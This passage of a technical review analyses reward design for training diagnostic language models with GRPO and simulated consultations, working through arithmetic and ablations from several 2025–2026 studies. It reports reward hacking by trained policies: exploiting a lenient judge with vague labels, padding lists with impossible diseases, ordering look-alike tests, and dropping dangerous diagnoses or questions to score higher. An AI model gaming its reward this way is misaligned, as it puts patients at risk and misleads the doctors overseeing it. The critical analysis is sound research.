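0.73 × 0.5 + 0.21 × 0.3 + 0.06 × 0.1 ≈ 0.43

The next table adds the examination bonus. It assumes that a single guess can't earn the bonus, because there is nothing for a test to distinguish, and that both longer lists do:

| List | τ = 0.8 | τ = 0.8, with bonus | τ = 1.5 | τ = 1.5, with bonus |
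|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strain, reflux | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Strain, reflux, embolism | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

At 0.8, the bonus makes the full list score higher than a single guess, but the highest-scoring answer is still strain and reflux without the embolism. Including the embolism would score best only if the judge withheld the bonus from the shorter list. At 1.5, the full list scores lower than the single guess even with the bonus.

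GRPO can strengthen this pressure. Suppose two answers in a group list strain and reflux, two others add the embolism, and all four receive the bonus. The shorter lists score slightly higher when the diagnosis is strain or reflux, which is 80% of the time, and the longer lists score higher only when it is the embolism. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, even a small difference in score gives the higher-scoring pair an advantage of +1 and the other pair −1.

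Before any bonus, the three-item list scores 0.07 lower than the single guess at a temperature of 0.8 and 0.12 lower at 1.5. By this arithmetic, the lower temperature only reduces the penalty for a broad search, though Hua and colleagues describe it as encouraging one.

Their ablation fits the arithmetic only in part:

| Diagnostic reward | Right diagnosis in initial list (%) | Right final diagnosis (%) | Average initial list length |
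|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the right diagnosis anywhere | 62.4 | 31.4 | 9.56 |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2 | 32.5 | 8.66 |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2 | 31.6 | 7.25 |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8 | 38.2 | 7.39 |

With a plain reward for any hit, the policy used nearly all of the ten places that the prompt allows. The rank-sensitive reward shortened the lists, especially at the higher temperature, but they stayed much longer than one or two entries. The prompt probably helped to keep them long, since it tells the model to list all the related diagnoses and then remove the very unlikely ones. The policy also has no exact probabilities to work with. So the arithmetic shows which way the reward pushes, but this training run moved the policy only part of the way. The ablation doesn't show whether the diseases dropped from the lists were dangerous.

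### Making a dangerous disease worth listing

Hua and colleagues' reward has no term for how dangerous a disease is. A doctor would keep the embolism on the list even at a 10% probability, because it can kill the patient and a scan can rule it out. CASANDE's end-of-conversation reward does account for danger. If the embolism is the only severe disease in the reference differential, the model loses a full point for leaving it out, however unlikely it is.

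The pathology reward would need far less than that. At a temperature of 0.8, the list with the embolism scores only 0.02 below the two-item list, so a credit of 0.05 for including the embolism would be enough in this example. The credit should depend on a reference differential, as CASANDE's does. If the reward gave credit for any severe disease, the policy would learn to list an embolism, a heart attack and a torn aorta for every patient. But reference differentials are scarce. Only 40% of the pathology training cases had one, and CASANDE had one for every patient only because its patients were synthetic.

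Another option is to fix the length of the list, which removes the benefit of dropping an entry. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to give exactly three diagnoses for each DDXPlus patient. The model earned a point for each diagnosis that appeared in the reference differential. Its lists contained 0.79 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.62 for three separate answers from a model trained to give one. However, its first diagnosis was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model.

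A list of fixed length would include the younger patient's embolism, but only because it is the third most likely disease. A harmless condition with a probability of 12% would push it off the list. In a second version, the model also states its confidence in each diagnosis and loses reward when those figures are poorly calibrated. This version found almost as many correct diagnoses (0.77), and it lets a doctor who sees "embolism, 10%" judge for herself whether that is high enough to act on.

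Evaluations can also account for severity. *SkinFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grades a skin-disease model with a protocol that credits near misses that would lead to the same treatment and strictly penalizes errors about whether a growth is malignant. An evaluation like this could reveal that a list reward has made a model drop dangerous diseases from its list, which a simple count of hits would miss.

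### Vague labels and impossible diseases

The expected diagnostic reward can't exceed the probability of the most likely entry, but a policy can raise that limit by listing a broad label. A broad label is more likely to be correct than any single disease it covers, because it combines their probabilities. For example, "non-cardiac chest pain" covers strain, reflux and embolism. If the judge accepts it as a match for all three, its expected reward is 0.90, compared with 0.50 for "strain". This answer is also dangerous because it could reassure a doctor whose patient has an embolism.

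Hua and colleagues report this exploit. Their judge favored vague descriptions that matched many diseases, and the policy took advantage of it.

Hua and colleagues also found that policies added rare diseases to every case, sometimes ones that were impossible for the patient's sex. The formula barely penalizes this. Adding a fourth disease with no chance of being right to the younger patient's list lowers the expected diagnostic reward at a temperature of 0.8 only from 0.434 to 0.427. Hua and colleagues attribute the added rare diseases to unusual cases in the training data. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a rare disease is probably the right answer more often in this training set than in a hospital.

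They added two defences to the judge's instructions. The first, *conflict detection*, flags entries that clearly contradict the confirmed diagnosis, such as testicular cancer when the patient has ovarian cancer, or name a disease that doesn't exist. One such entry cancels the diagnostic reward for the whole list and triggers the 0.3 penalty. A list of three that ranks the right diagnosis first but includes one of these entries would get −0.3 instead of 0.73, before any examination bonus.

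This is a strong deterrent, but the judge applies it with hindsight, comparing each entry with a confirmed diagnosis that the policy wasn't given. The judge is instructed not to penalize diseases that doctors easily confuse with the right one, but if it is too strict, it could still penalize a sensible alternative that only later tests ruled out. That would give the policy another incentive to keep its lists short.

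The second defence, which Hua and colleagues call *differential-as-mirror*, gives the judge the reference differential. This list contains the confirmed diagnosis and related diseases that turned out to be wrong. If an entry matches most of these diseases, the judge marks it as too vague and applies the same penalty. When the younger patient's diagnosis is strain, "non-cardiac chest pain" also matches reflux and embolism, so it fails this check.

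The check needs a reference differential, so it could operate on only 384 of the 959 training cases. Suppose the judge catches "non-cardiac chest pain" in the 40% of cases that have one and accepts it whenever it fits in the other 60%. Its expected reward is then

0.6 × 0.90 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42

This is below the 0.50 for "strain", so a vague answer no longer scores higher for this patient. It would still score higher for a harder patient whose most likely disease has a probability of only 30%. The training prompt also tells the model to avoid labels such as "benign/malignant lesion", but an instruction alone doesn't change how the reward scores them.

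*MedUPS* (2026) describes a gentler approach. Its judge gives each answer 0 to 2 points for being correct, specific, grounded in the case and complete. The reward is

(3 × correct + specific + 2 × grounded + complete) ÷ 14

An answer that scores zero for specificity and full marks for everything else earns 12/14, or about 0.86. Vagueness therefore lowers the reward by at most a seventh of the maximum, as long as the judge still considers the answer correct. The developers chose these weights in advance and did not test others.

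Hua and colleagues report no ablation showing that their two defences work. Their comparison of rewards changes only the diagnostic formula and its temperature, and another changes parts of the simulator. They don't report how often either exploit occurred with and without the defences.

The trained model's published answers suggest that both habits survived to some extent. One patient was a 96-year-old woman with a growth on her eyelid, which turned out to be Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer caused by the virus HHV-8. The model's initial list of ten diagnoses didn't include it. The third entry, "metastatic tumor", covered the seven after it, including "metastatic lipoma", although a lipoma is a benign lump of fat and doesn't spread. The model reached the right diagnosis only after it asked for PCR, a method of detecting genetic material, without saying what to look for, and the result came back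 positive for HHV-8.

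## Rewarding the choice of tests in simulated consultations

A list of possible diagnoses helps a doctor mainly by showing her which tests to do next. To reward a model for choosing those tests, a developer needs more than patient records, which contain results only for the tests that doctors ordered. Suppose the man with the torn aorta had an ECG, a troponin test and a CT scan. If a policy orders a D-dimer test during training, the record has no result for it, so the developer can't tell whether the test would have helped. GRPO makes this harder because it samples several consultations per patient, and each may include different tests.

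Developers train diagnostic language models in simulators that respond to any request. When a test is missing from the record, some simulators generate a plausible result, as in Hua and colleagues' pathology study, and others reply that the test is unavailable.

### How DiagGym invents a result

In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called DiagGym and trained a diagnostic model, DiagAgent, inside it.

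DiagGym is a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 114,239 records from MIMIC-IV. Each record became a patient profile, which includes the final diagnosis, followed by the patient's tests in time order, 29 on average. DiagGym learned to predict the text of each result from the profile, the earlier results and the name of the test. When DiagAgent orders a test, DiagGym generates a result in the same way, whether or not the real patient had that test. DiagAgent receives the patient's history and the results so far, but not the final diagnosis.

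Three physicians reviewed DiagGym's results for 100 cases, and at least two of them judged 95 of the cases clinically coherent. Of three general-purpose or medical models that were only prompted to simulate results, the best reached 74%. However, these cases included only tests that the patients actually had. DiagGym is meant to supply results for tests they did not have, and there are no true values to compare those results with.

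### Three terms in DiagAgent's reward

At the end of a consultation, DiagAgent receives

reward = diagnosis + 0.5 × test overlap + turn bonus

The diagnosis term is 1 if a judge accepts the final diagnosis and 0 otherwise. The turn bonus is 0.1 if the consultation took no more than 12 turns. Test overlap is an F1 score that compares the tests DiagAgent ordered with a reference list:

2 × tests on both lists ÷ (tests ordered + tests on the reference list)

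Suppose the reference list for the man with chest pain is troponin, D-dimer and CT. An ultrasound probe passed down the gullet can also reveal a torn aorta, but it isn't on the list:

| Tests ordered | Diagnosis | Test overlap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin, D-dimer, CT | Right | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Those three and three unnecessary tests | Right | 0.67 | 1.43 |
| CT only | Right | 0.50 | 1.35 |
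| Ultrasound only | Right | 0 | 1.10 |
| Troponin, D-dimer, CT | Wrong | 1.00 | 0.60 |

A right diagnosis always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, regardless of the other terms in the reward. But a model that orders six tests, half of them unnecessary, gets a higher reward than one that goes straight to the CT scan that confirms the diagnosis.

Qiu and colleagues describe the turn bonus as a reward for using fewer turns, but it is the same for three turns as for twelve. If all five consultations in a GRPO group finish in time, they all get the bonus, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels it.

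Training started with supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 example consultations, followed by GRPO. The table shows results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 750 MIMIC-IV cases:

| Training | Average turns | Test overlap (%) | Right diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 10.1 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the full training set | 8.0 | 39.7 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 8.4 | 35.4 | 36.1 |
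| The same, then the diagnosis reward | 4.5 | 32.8 | 60.4 |
| The same, then diagnosis and test rewards | 5.5 | 43.9 | 61.5 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from rewarding the diagnosis. Adding the overlap term raised accuracy by 1.1 points here, 0.8 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 4.4 points in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The term had a much clearer effect on overlap itself and partly reversed the drop in the number of turns.

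The 14-billion-parameter version of DiagAgent scored 62.7%, about 11 points above the best of 13 other systems. On 1,507 cases from case reports, outpatient notes and DDXPlus, its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 was smaller, 63.8% to 60.1%. In both comparisons, the simulator DiagGym supplied the medical test results. Unlike its competitors, DiagAgent had trained on DiagGym's answers, so some of its lead may come from familiarity with the simulator.

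### What an overlap reward copies

Rewarding a policy for choosing the same tests as a doctor trains it to reproduce her habits, including any tendency to order too many. If she orders a blood count for everyone, the policy loses reward for leaving it out, even when the result could not have changed the diagnosis. The policy also loses reward if it orders a D-dimer that she forgot, even though ordering it was the more careful choice.

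DiagAgent's reference lists avoid some of this because DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, selected the tests most informative about the final diagnosis and dropped routine ones. But it made the selection knowing the diagnosis. If the man's troponin was normal, that result helped to rule out a heart attack but did little to establish a torn aorta. DeepSeek-V3 might therefore leave troponin off the list, and a policy that sensibly checked for a heart attack would lose reward.

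The same hindsight affects SIFT, which Li, Shung and Stadie designed in *Learning What Matters* to reward decisive findings instead of every finding. A language model is given the final diagnosis and scores each fact in the record from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a hallmark of the disease). In most of their experiments, the reward for a right diagnosis is 0.5 plus the share of the total score that the policy uncovered, minus a small penalty for each step. A wrong diagnosis receives only the penalty.

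On 81 test cases, mostly of rare diseases, SIFT raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 34.9% to 39.5%. On 75 hospital cases of three abdominal diseases, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 54.1%. But on pancreatitis, the trained model scored about 35%, the lowest of any model tested. Doctors diagnose pancreatitis from any two of three signs, so there may be no single hallmark to look for. For the hospital cases, a negative finding scores 0 unless it confirms the exact form of the disease. A scan that rules out a dangerous alternative therefore usually scores 0, much as Hua and colleagues' list reward gave no credit for considering an unlikely embolism.

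### Crediting a test by what happens next

Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedAction*, make a similar criticism of overlap rewards. They point out that published case reports can include redundant tests, or tests done to manage the patient after diagnosis, while omitting many reasonable ones. Their consultations come from 2,896 such reports, and their simulator answers requests for missing tests with "unavailable".

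Their alternative makes credit for a test depend on the policy's next diagnosis. After every turn, the policy names its leading diagnosis, and the reward measures how many links separate it from the reference diagnosis in PrimeKG, a public knowledge graph. A test counts only if the distance stays the same or shrinks once the result arrives. The test reward is

documented tests that count ÷ all tests that are ordered, documented or both

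The reward caps this at 0.4 and adds 1 for a right final diagnosis. Smaller terms encourage a readable format and discourage ordering the same test under another name.

For example, suppose a case report documents eight tests and the policy orders three of them. An overlap reward is 3/8, or about 0.38. If the policy's leading diagnosis moves farther from the reference after one of the three, the new reward is 2/8, or 0.25.

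Hsu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, first on example consultations and then with GRPO. The first two columns of results show accuracy on two sets of published cases, the second of which consists of rare diseases. The last column shows the share of tests after which the leading diagnosis moved away from the reference:

| Test reward | MedR-Bench | MedAction-300-Hard | Moved away |
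|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 64% | not given |
| Overlap | 75% | 73% | 15.2% |
| Overlap, only for tests that count | 77% | 73% | 4.6% |

Hsu and colleagues added this experiment in an appendix after peer review, so the reviewers never assessed it. The two-point difference on MedR-Bench is also smaller than the standard deviation between evaluation runs, which was 2.4 points for the final model.

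The fall from 15.2% to 4.6% is large, but the reward trains the policy on exactly this measure. The share of tests after which the diagnosis moved closer hardly changed (34.7% with the overlap reward and 35.1% with the new one). So the fall in tests after which the diagnosis moved further away must have been matched almost entirely by a rise in tests that left the distance unchanged, from about 50% to 60%.

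A policy can avoid bad changes to its leading diagnosis by changing it less often. If it wrongly starts with a heart attack and keeps that diagnosis through five documented tests, all five tests count, although it loses the point for the final diagnosis. The reward can also penalize a reasonable inference. If the leading diagnosis is a torn aorta and the troponin comes back raised, moving a heart attack to the top of the list may be sensible, but the troponin test then no longer counts. A normal troponin that leaves the leading diagnosis unchanged does count, so this reward gives credit for ruling out a heart attack where SIFT usually wouldn't.

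Hsu and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for tests and diagnoses that an embedding model scored as similar to the documented ones. The policy consistently exploited this by ordering tests with similar names but different diagnostic uses, or by quickly settling on a wrong disease in the right organ. In another failure, the policy ordered the same common tests for every patient. A small bonus for varied outputs prevented this.

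The final model's tests cost an estimated $1,011 per case at American Medicare rates, and it was right on 70% of those 100 cases. The figures were $841 and 46% for the untrained model, and $1,162 and 62% for OpenAI's o3-mini. In an earlier review, a clinician who didn't know which model was which judged 66.5% of the tests ordered by a smaller MedAction model appropriate, compared with 48.3% of o3-mini's. That smaller model had only supervised fine-tuning, so the review doesn't show whether the new reward improves the choice of tests.

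### Paying less for a diagnosis without evidence

Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text. The simulated consultations come from published rare-disease cases and usually take 20 to 30 decisions. The model can question the patient, perform 21 kinds of physical examination, order 42 kinds of test, consult eight specialist departments and search the medical literature. To get a report on a scan, the model has to order the scan and then send it to the right department.

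If a case has images, the reward for the diagnosis is

correctness × (0.10 + 0.90 × √coverage)

Coverage is the share of the available image records for which the policy obtained a specialist's report. Suppose the man with the torn aorta has four such records. A correct diagnosis earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with one, 0.74 with two and 1.00 with all four. A wrong diagnosis earns 0 however many reports the policy collects, whereas DiagAgent could earn 0.60 for choosing the right tests even if its diagnosis was wrong.

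Some training cases contain a deliberately wrong image, such as a CT scan instead of the X-ray the policy ordered, or an image of another part of the body. The safe response is to notice the mismatch and defer the case to a human clinician, and the reward has separate terms for these two steps. The same case appears in clean and corrupted versions, so the policy can't learn to defer just by recognizing the patient.

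The policy trained with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares decisions made at similar stages of different consultations. The table gives results for 2,500 uncorrupted cases, followed by the share of corrupted images that each model caught. "Right with evidence" means that the diagnosis was right and the policy had also obtained at least half of the available test findings. All figures are percentages:

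| Model | Right diagnosis | Right with evidence | Findings obtained | Wrong type of image caught | Wrong body part caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained | 16.3 | 6.6 | 30.8 | 92.9 | 57.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.7 | 18.8 | 57.1 | 92.2 | 73.3 |
| GRPO | 34.5 | 30.8 | 73.9 | 85.4 | 60.6 |
| GiGPO | 37.1 | 32.5 | 73.2 | 82.2 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 37.9 | 25.7 | 53.5 | 95.4 | 85.7 |
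| GPT-5 | 54.2 | 43.2 | 62.8 | 97.8 | 88.7 |

Reinforcement learning made the model better at diagnosis and much more thorough, but worse at detecting wrong images. It detected 73.3% of images of the wrong body part after supervised fine-tuning, but only 52.6% after GiGPO. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the training signal covered both kinds of corruption together and so gave the policy little training in distinguishing them. They also caution that the models ordered different images and so weren't tested on the same set. False alarms on clean images also fell, from 3.9% to 2.2%, which suggests that the policy had become less likely to flag images in general.

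The model also became less efficient. It used 17.8 turns per case on examinations, tests and referrals, up from 10.2 after supervised fine-tuning and close to the limit of 20, but the number of actions that revealed anything new rose only from 7.7 to 8.5. The coverage formula partly explains this, because full reward requires a report on every image in the published case and extra requests are not penalized. Li and colleagues describe another system, LA-CDM, that subtracts a penalty for the cost of tests. A similar penalty would have discouraged many of these turns, but one that is too large can teach a policy to stop too soon.

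In the main ablations, Zhan and colleagues removed parts of the training procedure and measured accuracy on cases that at least one earlier model had solved. The full method scored 41.7%. Accuracy fell by about 1.8 points without the step-by-step comparisons, 1.9 without normalized advantages and 1.8 without a rule that favored informative cases. None of these ablations removed the coverage term, so the extra evidence gathering may come from that term, from the gradually increasing limit on turns, or from learning that more findings lead to better diagnoses.

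Two senior physicians reviewed 200 consultations that had ended in an accepted diagnosis. They rated 83% of the consultations at least 4 out of 5 for how well the evidence supported the diagnosis, and 67% at least 4 on all three scales. The review left out wrong diagnoses, so it can't show how the model uses evidence when its diagnosis is wrong.

### Learning from the simulator's mistakes

A policy learns what each test is good for from the results the simulator returns, so it can also learn the simulator's errors. Li and colleagues documented such errors in their own simulator, a general-purpose language model given the full record and the diagnosis. One patient had swallowed mercury, and the only mercury measurement in his record was from urine. In 16 runs, the policy asked for a blood level. The simulator's answers ranged from normal to 185 ng/mL with advice to treat immediately, and in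 one run it presented the urine value as a blood result.

In another case, the patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, and the policy ordered a CT scan that the real patient never had. The simulator declined to give a result in one run out of four and invented one in the other three. Two of the invented results showed no gallstones, and the policy got the diagnosis wrong both times. The third didn't mention gallstones, and the policy got the diagnosis right. If these runs were in one GRPO group, training would reinforce the run with the right diagnosis and discourage the two with the wrong one, although the policy had ordered the same test in each.

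SIFT's reward limits the damage from invented findings, because they match nothing on the list of scored facts and earn no credit. But the reward for a correct diagnosis still depends on how the policy interprets them. Li and colleagues also tried a simulator that refused every undocumented test, and found that the policy then received too little information to learn from.

Consistent errors in simulated test results can teach a policy something false, whereas random errors mostly add noise. DiagGym generates each result with the final diagnosis as an input, so its results could fit that diagnosis more neatly than real ones do. Suppose a hospital test misses 10% of patients with a disease but the simulated version never misses any. The policy would learn that a normal result rules the disease out. In the hospital, if 30% of the patients tested have the disease and the test gives no false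 positives, about 4% of those with a normal result would still have it. Qiu and colleagues checked that simulated values are distributed much like real ones, but that check doesn't show how often a simulated test misses a disease.

Marking a test as unavailable can also mislead a policy. In Hsu and colleagues' consultations, a test is unavailable if the published report doesn't mention it, which is more likely when the test has little to do with the disease. The policy could therefore learn to treat "unavailable" as evidence against the condition it was testing for. When generating their example consultations, Hsu and colleagues even instructed the model to treat an unavailable key test as a reason to change diagnostic direction. In a hospital, a broken CT scanner is no evidence against a torn aorta, and the right response is to send the patient somewhere with a working scanner.

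The simulators also leave out the passage of time. DiagGym's training data include only the earliest result of any repeated test, and MedAction's reward discourages repeating a test. Neither is likely to teach a policy to measure troponin again after an hour, as Inoue and Minamino recommend. A simulated patient also doesn't get worse while the policy decides. In one failure that Qiu and colleagues published, DiagAgent correctly diagnosed a ruptured ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb that had begun to bleed dangerously) but never called for resuscitation or a surgeon. They consider treatment outside the model's purpose, but a doctor seeing this patient could not separate diagnosis from treatment.

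### Whether the skills carry over to real patients

None of the four studies tested its model in real consultations, either with patients or with the doctors treating them. The closest evidence comes from the 14-billion-parameter version of DiagAgent, which named the right diagnosis for 87.9% of MIMIC-IV patients when it was given the real results of the reference tests. When it chose the tests itself and DiagGym supplied the results, it was right for 62.7%. The first figure probably overstates its accuracy, because the reference consultations also contain provisional diagnoses that DeepSeek-V3 wrote knowing the final diagnosis. That figure shows that DiagAgent can interpret real results, but not that it would have ordered the right tests.

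Zhan and colleagues tested their model in other simulators. On MTMedDialog, a set of consultations from another team, the GiGPO version scored 48.7% and the GRPO version 49.5%, the two best results among the models they compared. The model is therefore less likely to have learned only the quirks of its own simulator. But simulators built on language models may share some quirks, such as patients who answer every question clearly.

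A developer could go further without risk to patients by having the model suggest the next test during real consultations while the doctor, who doesn't see the suggestion, makes the decisions. If the doctor orders the same test, the developer can give the model the real result. Otherwise, reviewers can judge whether the suggestion was reasonable, but the result of the suggested test remains unknown, and developers built simulators because of this gap in the data.

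## When an outcome reward teaches a model to ask too little

Rewarding only the diagnosis made DiagAgent more accurate but nearly halved the length of its consultations. It is hard to say whether the missing tests mattered, because nobody knows the best sequence of tests for those patients. Murphy and Saenz studied the same problem in simulators simple enough for a program to calculate the best policy exactly.

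### Three tasks with a known best policy

Each simulated patient has a hidden condition and a fixed set of findings, each present or absent. The policy starts with only a brief description, such as an adult with acute chest pain and no results. On each turn it either asks about one finding or commits to a final action, which ends the case.

| Task | Hidden condition | Findings available | Final actions |
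|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics (chest or abdominal pain) | No, moderate or high severity | 18 | 5, including emergency treatment |
| Medication refills | No, moderate or high severity | 12 | 5, including a dose change |
| Anticoagulant dosing | Risks of clotting and bleeding (9 combinations) | 6 | 3 (no, reduced or full treatment) |

The outcome reward is

utility of the final action − 0.03 × number of questions

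The utility comes from a table with one value for each pair of hidden condition and action. Murphy and Saenz wrote these values by hand, and no clinical experts validated them.

Since the program has access to every probability in the simulator, it can calculate how much each possible answer would improve the choice of action. The best policy asks the most valuable question, updates its probability estimates, and stops when no remaining question is valuable enough to justify asking it. In the diagnostics task, it asks 3.9 questions on average.

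One test case is an emergency that begins with abdominal pain. The best policy asks four questions, chooses emergency treatment and gets a reward of 0.83, which implies a utility of 0.95 before the 0.12 penalty for questions. A policy trained on the outcome reward usually acted differently, and in 6 of 12 attempts it asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, for a reward of 0.17 (a utility of 0.20 minus a 0.03 penalty).

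The penalty for each question is too small to justify asking so few. In an emergency, the right treatment scores 0.75 more than admission, so a question raises the expected score if it has more than a 4% chance of changing the decision from admission to the right treatment. By the test given earlier, the reward is therefore not misspecified, because a careful clinician would outscore a hasty one, but training failed to find the careful policy.

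### Three training methods

Murphy and Saenz trained a 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma on 300 cases per task, using GRPO to compare eight attempts at each case. The first method used the outcome reward alone.

The second added a bonus for information. After each answer, the simulator updates the probabilities of the hidden conditions and measures the remaining uncertainty as entropy, the sum of −*p* log *p* over the conditions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a fifty-fifty choice has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The bonus for a question is the fall in entropy after its answer, multiplied by λ, a weight the developer chooses.

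The third method trained asking and deciding separately. In one phase, the policy could only ask questions, and its reward depended on whether the answers were enough to identify the hidden condition. In the other, it chose an action from the findings it had gathered, and its reward was the utility of that action. The two phases had separate updates, so asking fewer questions couldn't directly make up for a worse decision.

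All three methods faced the same final test, which used the outcome reward without any bonus.

### A higher average with fewer questions

The table shows the diagnostics results. Only 2 of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the high-risk column illustrates a possible failure but can't show how common it is. The 35 moderate-risk cases are stronger evidence, and the table gives the share of them in which at least one of 12 attempts scored within 0.03 of the best policy. The last column adds the deductions for asking questions back to the overall value, so it reflects only the quality of the decisions.

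| Training | Overall value | High-risk value | Moderate cases near best | Questions | Value before charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 | 0.34 |
| Outcome reward and information bonus | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 | 0.38 |
| Separate phases, step 40 | 0.329 | 0.248 | 63% | 4.4 | 0.46 |
| Separate phases, step 60 | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 | 0.45 |

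The outcome reward raised the overall value by 0.034, but about 0.020 of that came from asking fewer questions, and the decisions barely improved. The value on high-risk cases fell by 0.062, but only 2 of the 60 cases were high-risk, so this lowered the overall value by only 0.002.

The figures for the outcome reward and the information bonus are each averages over three training runs. On moderate cases, the bonus raised the share near the best policy from 38% to 67%, with standard deviations of 18 and 10 points. The gain in overall value is less certain because the ranges of the two sets of runs overlap. On the two high-risk cases, one outcome-reward run never came close to the best policy, while every run with the bonus came close on one of them, the abdominal case that the untrained model could already handle.

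But the bonus didn't restore careful questioning. Policies trained with it still asked about half as many questions as the best policy, and only 1.1 to 1.5 questions per high-risk case.

Training in separate phases produced the best decisions but too many questions. At step 40, the share of harmless cases near the best policy had fallen from 48% to 4%. The drop may be less serious than it sounds, because two unnecessary questions carry a 0.06 penalty, which puts an otherwise perfect consultation outside the 0.03 margin. The step-40 results are optimistic because Murphy and Saenz chose that version for doing well on the test cases, and by step 60 the method's advantage on high-risk cases had disappeared. They ran this method only once.

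The ranking is sensitive to the penalty for each question. At 0.03, the information-bonus policy scores 0.313 and the final version of the separate-phase policy scores 0.304. At 0.02, the same policies would score about 0.33 and 0.35, reversing the order. Avoiding a missed emergency might well justify a few more questions than these penalties allow, but the experiment can't settle that because the penalties are invented.

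### Why training removes questions

As with the ranked lists, GRPO can turn a small difference in reward into a strong training signal. Suppose the model wrongly admits the patient in all eight attempts at the abdominal emergency, four times after one question and four times after three. The one-question attempts each get a reward of 0.17 and the three-question attempts 0.11, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Training therefore discourages the policy from collecting extra findings until it can use them to choose a better action.

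This is harder to correct because emergencies are rare. If the training cases had roughly the same mix as the test cases, only 10 to 20 of the 300 were high-risk. The policy benefited from asking fewer questions in every case, but it could learn the consequences of missing an emergency only from those 10 to 20.

Outcome rewards don't always shorten consultations, though. In *PCQC*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for the right answer and no penalty for asking questions. GRPO raised the average number of questions from 1.46 to 2.25, and accuracy on four tests rose from 49.5% to 58.7%. This suggests that a penalty on questions affects consultation length, but DiagAgent's consultations became shorter without one. The starting policy probably matters too, since DiagAgent began with more than eight turns, some of them likely unnecessary, while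 the Qwen model began by asking very few questions.

Their own method improved the choice of questions without encouraging more of them. At a given point in a consultation, the policy proposes four questions and a simulated patient answers them all. A separate model then estimates how probable the right diagnosis is after each answer. A question gets credit if its answer raises that probability by more than the average for the four. Because questions are compared only with each other, asking another one earns nothing by itself. Accuracy rose to 63.1% with 1.51 questions per case. The cases came from benchmarks in which the policy could see the answer options, so fewer questions may be enough there than in a clinic. *ProMed* (2025) instead rewards questions according to the diagnostic value of the facts they uncover.

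### When a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

A bonus for useful steps can easily lead a policy away from its goal. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on this problem, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The program earned a bonus for moving towards the goal but received no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

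Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The developer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and the bonus for moving from *s* to *s′* is

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, γ equals 1, so moving towards the goal earns a bonus and moving away incurs an equal penalty. Ng and colleagues proved that such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, and that any other bonus based on moves between situations can change it unless the developer knows more about the task.

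To see why, add up the bonuses over a consultation without discounting. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

Φ(end) − Φ(start)

The starting potential doesn't depend on the policy, but the final one may. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the starting potential is 0, the totals are 1,000 and 110, so the bonus makes the ending with no reward look better. Grześ showed that setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends restores the guarantee.

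*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that the same construction works when a policy has access only to beliefs about the true situation. The information bonus in the diagnostics task has almost this form, with a potential equal to the negative of the remaining entropy.

Suppose the man with chest pain initially has a 10% chance of a dangerous condition and a 90% chance of a harmless one. He says that the pain is ripping, which raises the danger to 50%, and his unequal pulses then raise it to 97%:

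| After | Chance of danger | Entropy (nats) | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 10% | 0.325 | |
| Ripping pain | 50% | 0.693 | −0.368 |
| Unequal pulses | 97% | 0.135 | 0.558 |

The total is 0.190, the initial entropy minus the final entropy. The first question loses reward because its answer made a rare danger more plausible, which increased the uncertainty. The policy recovers the loss only by following up, which discourages it from stopping halfway through a worrying case. But a policy that asks once and stops gets a lower bonus than one that never asks.

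The final entropy depends on what the policy asks, and no final term in the reward cancels the bonus. The bonus therefore rewards ending the consultation with less uncertainty, even if the extra certainty would not change the treatment. With a high enough weight, the best-scoring policy keeps asking questions after the right action is clear. Murphy and Saenz say that potential-based shaping motivated their bonus, but they don't claim that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged.

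Grześ's correction, which sets the final potential to zero, would not have helped Murphy and Saenz. Every attempt at a case would receive the same total bonus, equal to the initial entropy, and GRPO would cancel it, as it cancels DiagAgent's turn bonus when every attempt earns it. The information bonus can influence this version of GRPO only by changing which consultations score best. Their name for the method, "credit-assignment GRPO", is a little misleading. They add the bonuses into one reward for the whole consultation, so useful and useless questions in the same attempt still get the same advantage.

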